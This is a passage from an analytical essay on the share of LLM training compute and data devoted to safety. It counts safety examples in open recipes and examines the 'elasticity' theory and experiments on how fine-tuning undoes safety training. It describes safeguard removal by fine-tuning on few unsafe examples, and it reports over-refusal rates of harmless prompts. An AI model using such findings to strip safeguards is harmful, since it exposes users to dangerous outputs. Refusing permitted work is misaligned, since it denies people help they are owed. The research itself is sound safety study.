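The same training could raise the safety share under the broad count while lowering it under the narrow one. Penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions apply during coding and agent tasks, so they expand along with those tasks. A developer that counted every task with such a penalty as safety training could therefore report a rising share.

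### Research compute

All these percentages describe the training of a finished model, which is a minor part of what a company spends. Before the final run, companies try out ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, or around $500 million out of $5 billion. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public.

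The exact percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to 12.2%. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. But the general result holds for three companies of very different sizes.

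Some of the remaining spending goes to safety. Deliberative alignment, for example, needs other models to write and filter its training data. DeepSeek counted the 5,000 GPU-hours it used to create SFT data for R1, but its V3 total explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. A company could therefore put much more compute into safety than you would estimate from its training runs, or much less if most of its experiments are about capabilities.

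Safety's share of total research spending is the better measure of how seriously a company takes safety. Its share of the final run matters more for explaining why a model's safety is shallow, because experiments affect the released model only through what the company learns from them, not by changing its weights.

### Compute and information

Compute may also be a poor measure of how much a model has been taught. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning for the same amount of compute.

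In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, or about 11 on average because some tokens are more common than others. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most of this information from context, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ weights, which can store around $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token, though the match depends on rough guesses about GPT-4.

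In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries this much information on average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result gives at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate it gives only 0.08 bits, because the result is easy to predict. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. An agent task of a million tokens gives about 3 million times less per token than pretraining.

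Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, though perhaps only a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, since whether a proof was correct matters more for the task than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is worth very little. To explain why reinforcement learning still works so well, Ord suggests that it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches many things at once.

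In his later paper, Ord added evidence about performance to the argument. On a mathematics benchmark, o1's score rises from about 20% to 80% when it uses 100 times as much compute to answer. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rises only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000 figure rests on slopes from a few points in OpenAI's charts, and that the methods have probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek uses. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost. The reply is persuasive about the slope but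 doesn't address the one-bit limit. Better methods can get closer to that limit, and shorter attempts can produce more results with the same compute, but a pass-or-fail result on a long task still carries at most one bit.

A safety share of 0.05% measured in compute could be many times larger measured in information, so a tiny compute share can be misleading. Suppose a model learns to imitate a 300-token refusal and also makes a 16,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem. By the rules above, the refusal takes about a seventieth as much compute as the attempt. At 3 bits per token, the refusal could carry up to 900 bits, compared with 1 bit for the attempt.

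However, most of those 900 bits would concern the wording of the refusal. The lesson the developer cares about, that the model should refuse this kind of request, may take only a few bits, and another hundred similar examples might add almost nothing to it. Safety training by reinforcement learning doesn't have the same advantage over mathematics training, because the model gets only a score for each complete answer. It gets that score sooner, though, because safety answers are usually shorter.

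## How much safety data open recipes contain

Some developers publish the data they use after pretraining, so anyone can count the safety examples. In the best-documented recipes, safety data makes up 0.3% to 12% of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and a far smaller share of all training tokens. None of these recipes uses a safety dataset in reinforcement learning.

### Counting by dataset

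Most of the safety data comes from three public datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix combine harmful and harmless requests, some direct and some disguised to get around a model's refusals. CoCoNot collects requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, for example because they are unsafe or lack necessary information.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The institute reused Tülu 3's three safety datasets for Olmo 3, which has a reasoning version, Think, and a version that answers directly, Instruct. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model built for many languages. The model's SFT data includes CoCoNot and a set of 46,808 examples that mixes chat and safety, so its safety share can only be given as a range.

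| Recipe | Text-prediction tokens | Safety in SFT | Safety prompts in preference training | Safety datasets in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Starts from Llama 3.1 | 110,983 of 939,344 (11.8%) | 63,695 of 425,145 (15.0%) | None |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 6.05 trillion | 89,642 of 2,268,468 (4.0%) | 11,881 of 200,000 (5.9%) | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 6.05 trillion | 110,295 of 2,152,112 (5.1%) | 26,671 of 259,922 (10.3%) | None |
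| Apertus | 15 trillion | 10,793 to 57,601 of 4,184,087 (0.3% to 1.4%) | No separate count | No online reinforcement learning |

The preference figure for Tülu 3 is for the pool of available prompts. The final mixes were smaller (271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-weight model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-weight model), and their share of safety prompts may differ.

Olmo 3 Think's safety share is a third of Tülu 3's, but it has four fifths as many safety examples. The share is smaller mostly because Olmo 3 Think has much more mathematics and code data. One mathematics collection supplies 752,997 examples, but it includes up to 16 worked solutions for each problem, so it may contain only about 50,000 distinct problems, fewer than the number of safety examples. Safety would therefore make up more than 4% of distinct prompts.

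Counting by dataset name also overstates how many examples teach refusal. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper behind WildGuardMix, describes a training set of 86,759 items that includes harmless requests and compliant answers. Many of these examples still belong in the narrow count because they teach a model which requests to refuse and which to answer. CoCoNot's questions with missing information are harder to justify as safety data.

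An automatic classifier gives a different estimate. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran one on the Tülu 3 mix and on SmolTalk, the 1.1 million examples used to train a small open model called SmolLM2. It rated 97% of Tülu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk as safe, leaving roughly 28,000 and 11,000 examples that were not rated safe. None of the SmolTalk components they describe is a safety dataset, so counting safety datasets by name would put its safety share at zero.

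The broad count depends mainly on what "rule-following" means. Olmo 3 Think has 358,915 examples of following exact instructions, such as to write a set number of paragraphs. Including them would raise its share from 4% to about 20%, though few people worried about AI safety would count them.

At least for Tülu 3, the developers chose the safety share and were not limited by a shortage of examples. They used 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak and 50,000 from WildGuardMix. WildJailbreak alone contains more than 262,000 prompt-response pairs, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), which uses it as a test set. Using all of both datasets would have raised Tülu 3's safety share to about 30%.

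### From examples to tokens

We can work out safety's share of all training tokens for Olmo 3 Think, given an assumption about length. Suppose a safety example averages 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The 7-billion-weight model went through the SFT data twice and the preference data once, and each preference pair has two answers:

$$(89{,}642 \times 2 \times 1{,}000) + (11{,}881 \times 2 \times 1{,}000) \approx 203 \text{ million tokens}$$

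Dividing by the 6.05 trillion tokens of text prediction gives 0.0034%, or about one token in 30,000. If the average example were 3,000 tokens long, the share would be one token in 10,000. Adding the rest of post-training to the total barely changes the share, because even at 10,000 tokens per example, two passes over all the SFT data come to about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text-prediction total.

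Safety data probably makes up well under 4% of SFT tokens, because worked solutions in mathematics and code tend to be longer than answers to safety prompts.

Olmo 3 Instruct received more safety training than its row in the table shows. It starts from the Think model after SFT, so it has learned from both sets of safety examples. Together they contain nearly 200,000 examples, although many of the prompts probably overlap. Safety data is still a tiny share of all the tokens it was trained on.

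Token counts also understate the effort that goes into post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Think model spent about 47 days in pretraining, midtraining and long-document training, and about 9 days in post-training, including repeated runs to choose settings. Post-training therefore took about 16% of the time on the cluster, though safety was only a small part of post-training.

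### Removing and adding safety data

To test the effect of their safety data, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-weight model without it. The model's average score after SFT on six safety tests, where higher is safer, fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its scores on the other eleven benchmarks changed by less than two points each. They concluded that the safety data was largely independent of the rest of the training mix.

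That is good evidence that the safety data worked, but we can't learn much about depth from it. The safety tests were so similar to the training data that the researchers had to remove 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix for overlapping with the tests. They also kept unseen tests for every skill except safety. The experiment therefore measures prompt robustness on fairly familiar kinds of requests, but doesn't test reach or fine-tuning durability.

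The model also did well without any of the three datasets, scoring 74.7, almost the same as the 75.2 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of the remaining training answers, so the model may have learned some of their caution. If so, counting only the named safety datasets leaves out some of the training that made the model safer.

Two other runs from the same set of experiments help separate the amount of safety data from its share. Removing other data raises the safety share without adding a single safety example:

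| SFT mix | Safety examples | Safety share | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 110,983 | 11.8% | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 110,983 | 13.2% | 95.2 |
| Without mathematics | 110,983 | 18.3% | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 0 | 0% | 74.7 |

The share for the mix without mathematics assumes that the researchers removed all five mathematics datasets. Removing mathematics barely raised the safety score, though it should have helped the most if dilution were the main problem. Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the score more despite changing the safety share less. The kind of data mixed with the safety examples may therefore matter more than the amount. However, the differences are small, and a score that starts at 93 has little room to rise.

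For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested the opposite change. They started with a mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding safety data to the reasoning mix raised the average benchmark score from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly because chat and instruction-following improved. Adding it to the Instruct mix lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result among the eight categories tested. One coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0.

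This seems to conflict with the Tülu 3 result, but safety data was 12% of Tülu 3's mix and could have been as much as half of these smaller ones. Adding instruction-following data hurt the coding score nearly as much as adding safety data did, so the drop may have little to do with safety in particular. Neither comparison reports a safety score, so they help estimate how much safety data lowers other scores but not how much it improves safety.

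A much larger addition had clearer drawbacks. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix into 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. They then trained several finished models further, using SFT and preference training on a mix of this material and general instruction data. The table shows scores before and after for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The unsafe rate and the refusals come from translated and adapted versions of a standard set of harmful requests, and from harmless prompts with similar wording.

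| Model | Unsafe rate | Harmless prompts refused | Grade-school mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | 10.3% to 6.3% | 63.3 to 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 2.7% to 19.8% | 83.0 to 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | 84.0 to 68.5 |

Adding safety data clearly reduced harmful answers. But the new data also covered languages that the original safety data largely missed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused some of the loss in mathematics. Olmo 3's jump in refusals is a more direct drawback of the added safety data, though the team's human reviewers thought many of the supposedly harmless prompts read as harmful.

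Their tests of the original models show how much language can matter. On the English requests, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Instruct had an unsafe rate of 0%, compared with 8.5% for the 70-billion-weight Apertus, as we would expect from Olmo's larger share of safety data. After translation, the rates were 13.7% for Olmo and 13.0% for Apertus, so the larger share gave Olmo no advantage outside English. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the safety share.

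### Safety in preference training and reinforcement learning

The preference figures count prompts about safety, but the training on those prompts didn't necessarily reward the safer answer. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated the answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer always came from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer may usually have been safer, but nobody chose it for that reason.

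This could help explain why Tülu 3's safety score fell during preference training, even though safety prompts made up a larger share of the pool than in any other stage, including SFT. The score dropped from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70-billion-weight one.

Apertus did use safety criteria to score answers. Its developers divided 453,235 prompts into 380,537 standard ones and 72,698 on ideologically controversial subjects. A reward model scored answers to the standard prompts on general quality, which includes harmlessness. Another model scored answers to the controversial prompts against a charter of 11 articles, one of which concerns preventing harm. The broad count could include all the controversial prompts, which make up 16% of the prompts in this stage. There is no sensible narrow count, because a prompt can be politically controversial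 without being dangerous.

Like reinforcement learning, the Apertus method trains on scores, but it uses answers collected in advance. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also have a stage of online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it learns. In Tülu 3, the tasks were mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same kinds of task for OLMo 2, the institute's previous model. SmolLM3, a later model in the SmolLM series, had no reinforcement learning.

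Olmo 3 added code and general chat, and the chat prompts may have included a little safety training. For the Think model, 7,129 of the 104,869 prompts came from the Tülu 3 SFT mix. If filtering kept the same share of safety prompts as of other prompts in that mix, about 840 would be safety prompts, or 0.8% of all the Think model's prompts. A judge model compared answers with a reference answer or scored their general quality, so a refusal could have earned a reward if the reference was also a refusal. The safety score of the 32-billion-weight Think model rose during this stage, even though the stage had no safety dataset.

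Unlike the open recipes, those for DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 included safety in reinforcement learning. The open recipes give the most exact counts, but these may understate how much safety training commercial models receive at this stage. They also provide no test of Thomas Larsen's idea that safety has to be part of the training that teaches a model to do long tasks, because none of them included safety in that training.

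### What other developers disclose

Very few models are open enough for anyone to count the safety data used to train them. Shi and colleagues found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 give complete access to the data from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. Tülu 3 has public post-training data but starts from a Llama model whose pretraining data Meta hasn't released. When Lambert and colleagues checked a popular public ranking of chatbots in November 2024, none of the top 50 models had public post-training data.

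Developers of open-weight models often publish the size of a training stage but not its data. For example, Ettinger and colleagues could compare how many tokens were used to train models to handle long documents: 800 billion for Llama 3.1, 400 billion for Kimi K2 and 123 billion for DeepSeek-V3. These counts help estimate compute, but they don't show how many examples taught refusal. Qwen 3's developer hasn't released the base version of its 32-billion-weight model, so outsiders can't compare the model's behavior before and after post-training.

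The number of harmlessness prompts used to train DeepSeek's R1 is public, but outsiders can't inspect the prompts or recount them under a different definition.

The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish even that much, and testing the finished models is unlikely to reveal what they leave out. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data of OLMo 2, where they could check the answers. The best methods ranked a text from the training data above a comparable outside text only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those methods also needed the probability the model assigned to each token, and some required training the model further.

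## The theory that a large pretraining corpus pulls a model back

Olmo 3 Think's training contained roughly one safety token for every 30,000 tokens of other text. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University propose that an imbalance like this is why safety training comes undone so easily. They attribute the effect to elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretraining distribution when someone trains it further. The paper won a Best Paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

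Elasticity consists of two effects. Resistance means that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behavior than to move back. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it returns under training in the opposite direction. Both effects involve changes to the weights, so the theory could explain why fine-tuning easily undoes safety training, but it has little bearing on prompt attacks, which leave the weights unchanged. It is the most direct argument that a small safety share causes shallow safety, because its central quantity is the ratio between the sizes of two datasets.

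### A model as a compressor

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Compression works by giving common sequences short codes and rare ones long codes, so a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. Under the best code, a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The total over a text is the usual training loss, measured in bits, so training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, and lower is better.

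To simplify the mathematics, Ji and colleagues assume only two tokens, 0 and 1. Every possible response is then a path through a branching tree, with a weight that reflects how common the response is. They also assume that a model learns these weights perfectly down to some depth $d$ and learns nothing below it, and that larger models reach greater depths.

They also assume that the model fits all its training data at once. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small dataset that someone uses for further training. The probability that the model gives to a response $x$ is the average of its probabilities in the three datasets, weighted by size:

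$$p_D(x) = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1(x) + |D_2|\,p_2(x) + |D_3|\,p_3(x)}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

Up to a constant factor, the compression rate for dataset $i$ is the average cost of its responses under this shared distribution:

$$\gamma_i \approx -\frac{1}{d}\sum_x p_i(x)\log p_D(x)$$

To compare different datasets, Ji and colleagues use a normalized compression rate, which they get by subtracting $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of complete paths in the dataset's tree. The theorem is about how the rate changes as $D_3$ grows, and the subtraction doesn't affect that change.

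### The elasticity theorem

Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ be the size of the pretraining data relative to the alignment data, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ the relative size of the later dataset. For large $k$ and small $l$, the theorem is:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As the later dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing the alignment data, and this change is about $k$ times as large as the change for the pretraining data.

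The published versions differ on whether compression of the pretraining data also worsens. In the paper's main text, it improves slightly, which is why the formula has a minus sign. In the appendix's proof, compression worsens for both datasets. The project page from Peking University keeps the minus sign and also assumes that the pretraining corpus already contains some text like the alignment data and some like the later dataset. All the versions have the same factor of $k$.

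With that extra assumption, there is a simple reason for the factor. A model that fits $D_1$ and $D_2$ together has the lowest possible total cost for both. Near a minimum, a small change has almost no effect on the total, so any cost added to the alignment data comes off the pretraining data. The pretraining data has $k$ times as many tokens, so its gain per token is $k$ times smaller:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta\gamma_1 \approx -|D_2|\,\Delta\gamma_2$$

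Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, the same force acts on both springs, but the stiffer one stretches less. A dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in how well the model compresses that dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches.

Besides the joint fit, the theorem assumes that the datasets don't overlap and that the weights in each follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters. A Pareto distribution has many small values and a few very large ones, as city sizes do. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work on word frequencies and neural networks to support this choice of distribution, but list the assumption as the theory's main limitation.

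With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, the ratio $k$ is 10,000. Using ten times as much alignment data would only lower $k$ to 1,000, and the developer would need 10 trillion tokens to bring it down to 1. If durability depended on this ratio, no realistic increase in safety data would remove the imbalance.

The ratio can be misleading, though, because it doesn't show how large either change is. Suppose the pretraining corpus consists of three equal parts: ordinary text, safe responses and unsafe responses, with no response appearing in more than one part. The developer adds more safe responses as alignment data, and an attacker then adds 10 million tokens of unsafe ones. The table gives the results of a joint fit.

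| | 1 billion alignment tokens | 10 billion alignment tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio $k$ | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of safe responses before alignment | 33.333% | 33.333% |
| Probability of safe responses after alignment | 33.340% | 33.400% |
| Cost the attack adds to a safe response | 1.4 millionths of a bit | 1.4 millionths of a bit |
| Cost it removes from an average pretraining response | 0.14 billionths of a bit | 1.4 billionths of a bit |
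| Attack tokens needed to undo the alignment | 2 billion | 20 billion |

Ten times as much alignment data reduces $k$ to a tenth, yet the attack does the same damage to the safe responses. The ratio falls only because the change for the pretraining data is ten times as large. The final expressions in the paper's proof follow the same pattern, with the change for the alignment data shrinking in proportion to $1/k$ and the change for the pretraining data in proportion to $1/k^2$. A larger pretraining corpus therefore raises the ratio by reducing the change for the pretraining data, without increasing the change for the alignment data.

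The bottom row is a bigger problem for the theory. In a joint fit, undoing the alignment takes twice as many tokens as the developer used to produce it. Attackers have removed safeguards from real models with as few as ten examples, so alignment in the theorem's model is far more durable than in the models the theorem is supposed to explain. The theorem's model is also barely aligned. A billion tokens raise the probability of a safe response by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while InstructGPT became an assistant with far less data.

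### The experiments on resistance

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They split each fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a snapshot of the model after each part. They then collected the snapshots' answers to new prompts, and trained earlier snapshots to reproduce later ones' answers (forward training) and later snapshots to reproduce earlier ones' answers (inverse training). If pretrained behavior pulls a model back, inverse training should be easier, with a lower training loss.

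The table compares the first and last snapshots, with the inverse loss before the forward loss.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 0.1666, 0.2346 | 0.1835, 0.2345 | 0.2341, 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.2011, 0.2542 | 0.1825, 0.2429 | 0.2393, 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails, safe answers | 0.2845, 0.2883 | 0.2464, 0.2606 | 0.2277, 0.2709 |

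The inverse loss was lower here and in the 18 comparisons between neighboring snapshots, though sometimes by very little (the closest pair was 0.1719 and 0.1721). For both Llama 2 models, the gap between the first and last snapshots was smallest on the safety data, at 1% for the smaller model and 5% for the larger.

A lower loss could also occur because some answers are easier to learn than others. If fine-tuning made a model's answers more varied, a later snapshot's answers would be harder for any model to reproduce, even without a pull toward pretraining. Training an unrelated model on the earlier and later snapshots' answers would help separate the two explanations.

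### The experiments on rebound

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of the models' answers. They repeated the experiment with both models on film reviews, training first on positive reviews and then on negative ones, and measured how often the models continued the opening words of a review in a positive tone.

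Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but during the opposite training their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of the other models. In every case, most of the drop came from the first few examples, and then the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to rebound and the slow decline to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained state.

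They also looked for what makes rebound stronger. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterward. Later checkpoints of TinyLlama showed the same pattern. TinyLlama is a small open model whose developers released copies from different points in its pretraining, and Ji and colleagues compared the checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens and, for film reviews, also at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. In further film-review experiments, they found the same general behavior in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, when they used DPO for the reversal, and when they trained on negative reviews before positive ones.

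These experiments support the idea that fine-tuned behavior is easy to reverse, but they don't test the theorem's ratio. None of them compared the change in compression of the pretraining data with the change for the alignment data. Model size isn't part of $k$, so the Qwen comparison tests something the theorem doesn't cover.

The TinyLlama comparison does vary the size of the pretraining corpus, but its result is hard to reconcile with the joint fit. In the three-part example, doubling the pretraining corpus halves the damage that a given attack does to the safe responses, whereas TinyLlama's scores fell faster with more pretraining.

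*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) offers another explanation. Its experiments suggest that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues, including changes unrelated to alignment. A later checkpoint might then lose its safe behavior faster because each update does more damage, without any pull toward the pretraining distribution. The film-review and safety scores are consistent with both explanations. A general loss of stability should also damage other skills from earlier fine-tuning, including ones that the new data doesn't contradict.

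The effect of adding safe examples is awkward for both the theory and its practical use. In the spring comparison, more alignment data makes the spring stiffer, so it should stretch less. But the scores of models trained on 10,000 safe examples fell further and faster than those of models trained on 1,000. Their higher starting scores partly explain the larger fall, but not why they ended up with lower scores than the others.

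More of the same safety data could also make safe behavior less durable in commercial training, but these experiments are limited evidence for that. The largest safe dataset had only 10,000 examples, less than a tenth of the number in Tülu 3, and the models went straight from pretraining to this one narrow kind of fine-tuning. The result is still good evidence that extra safety data does not automatically make safe behavior harder to remove.

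### The order of training

Developers train a model in stages rather than on all the data at once, and an attacker later trains it on other data. Each update during the attack depends on the model's current weights and the new examples, so the pretraining corpus affects the update only through those weights.

Recent data has far more influence on a model than its share of all tokens would suggest. This helps explain why a small alignment dataset can change a model so much, and why an even smaller unsafe dataset can change it again. But it also allows a simpler explanation for the loss of safety, that the newest training overrides what came before. The elasticity theory adds the claim that the model moves toward its pretrained behavior in particular.

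That claim is hard to test with unsafe examples. A base model often answers harmful requests, and unsafe fine-tuning directly teaches a model to answer them, so both explanations predict the same outcome. The slowdown after a fast drop isn't decisive either, because learning usually slows as a model gets better at reproducing its new data, whether or not it is approaching an earlier state.

*Beyond Safe Data* cites elasticity in its case for moving safety material into pretraining. But the theorem assumes a joint fit, so a safety token counts the same wherever it appears in training. Under that assumption, moving a billion safety tokens from the end of training to the beginning would leave the final distribution unchanged. Early safety training may still work better for reasons that depend on the order of learning, which the theorem does not model.

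### A test by another group

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports the most useful outside test. Huang and colleagues gave base models basic instruction-following training on the Alpaca dataset, then trained them on safe answers to harmful prompts, and then on unsafe answers. The safety scores quickly returned to where they had been before the safety training, which confirms that the safe behavior is easy to reverse. But Huang and colleagues emphasize that the amount of earlier safety training made little difference to the return, whereas Ji and colleagues found that more safe data led to a faster and deeper fall.

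They found the same instability in the opposite direction. After fine-tuning on harmful advice made models misbehave broadly, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehavior. A pull toward pretraining could explain both cases if the pretrained model lies somewhere between the safe and misaligned ones. Elasticity would then also help developers repair a misaligned model.

Huang and colleagues explain the return differently. They divide the effect of each training update into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current distribution. In the simplest case, with one token to choose and no interaction between different tokens, the rebound force is:

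$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_j b_j^2$$

$s$ is the probability of a safe response, $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given that the response is safe, and $b_j$ is the probability of token $j$ given that it is unsafe. A negative value pushes the model toward less safe behavior. The sums of squares measure how concentrated the probability is within each group of responses.

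Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time and its unsafe responses are spread evenly over 100 tokens. If every safe response uses the same token, the first sum is 1 and the force is about −0.90. If the safe responses are spread evenly over ten tokens, the sum falls to 0.1 and the force to about −0.09. The model is equally safe in both cases, but the push away from safety is ten times weaker in the second. Neither the size of the pretraining corpus nor the number of safety examples appears in the formula.

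Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow safety data by building four versions of it from the same harmful prompts. The narrowest paired every prompt with one fixed refusal. The second used ten standard refusals, the third used ordinary safe answers written by another model, and the fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or technical. Models trained on the narrower versions reached lower safety scores and lost safety faster, even when compared from the same starting score.

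This also happened when the later training used Alpaca, which contains no examples meant to undo the safety training. The Alpaca result is better evidence of a pull toward earlier behavior than results from training on unsafe answers, because Alpaca doesn't directly teach the model to help with harmful requests. But Huang and colleagues had also trained the model on Alpaca before the safety training, and the dataset mostly teaches a model to do what the user asks. Training on it again could weaken refusals even without a pull from pretraining.

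Another measurement shows that the return is incomplete. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level, then measured how well those models still predicted the safe answers from the first stage. In one typical run with Gemma 2 2B, encoding the safe answers took about 2.0 bits per token before any safety training. It took 1.7 bits after 128 steps of safety training and the reversal, and 1.5 bits after 1,024 steps and the reversal. The model still compressed the safe answers better than it had before safety training, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of elasticity that measures distance by compression.

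The remaining trace made safe behavior easier to restore. When Huang and colleagues brought back the original safe answers, models with more steps of earlier safety training recovered faster, even though the extra training hadn't made safe behavior harder to remove. The same was true of harmful training, so a model that seems repaired may still be unusually easy to corrupt again.

Huang and colleagues say only that their experiments are consistent with their formula, because they couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size. The formula assumes supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and they don't know whether it holds at industrial scale.

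### Which later examples pull a model back

In April 2026, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) extended elasticity from whole datasets to individual examples. The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset to find out which examples damaged safety most.

The researchers calculated each example's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change the example would make to the weights. A large gradient usually means the example's answer is very different from what the model would have written. They then trained separate copies of each model on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with moderate gradients or 3,000 chosen at random.

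The table shows each model's unsafe rate on a set of harmful requests after this training, along with its divergence from its pretrained and aligned versions. Lower divergence means a closer match. Before the training, the unsafe rate was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

| Model | Examples | Unsafe rate | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
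| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left the model closest to its pretrained version. This is some of the best evidence for a pull toward the pretrained version, because none of the examples taught unsafe behavior. But even after the most damaging examples, Llama was still much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

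Large gradients also move the weights further, so the damage could come from the size of the updates. Bach and colleagues tested this by capping gradient size while training Qwen on four tasks in sequence. The cap reduced the average unsafe rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Selecting examples with moderate gradients instead helped much more, reducing the rate to 10.2%.

Bach and colleagues also tested whether the largest gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights. The last layer showed a weak tendency in that direction, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but the middle layers showed none. They call this preliminary support for elasticity.

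The content of the most damaging examples had little to do with safety. Many were classification tasks or factual questions with very short answers, where the aligned model would have written a longer reply. Learning to answer tersely may undo some of the chat behavior learned in post-training, including refusals. If so, the mismatch between old and new answer styles could matter more than how much safety data the model has seen.

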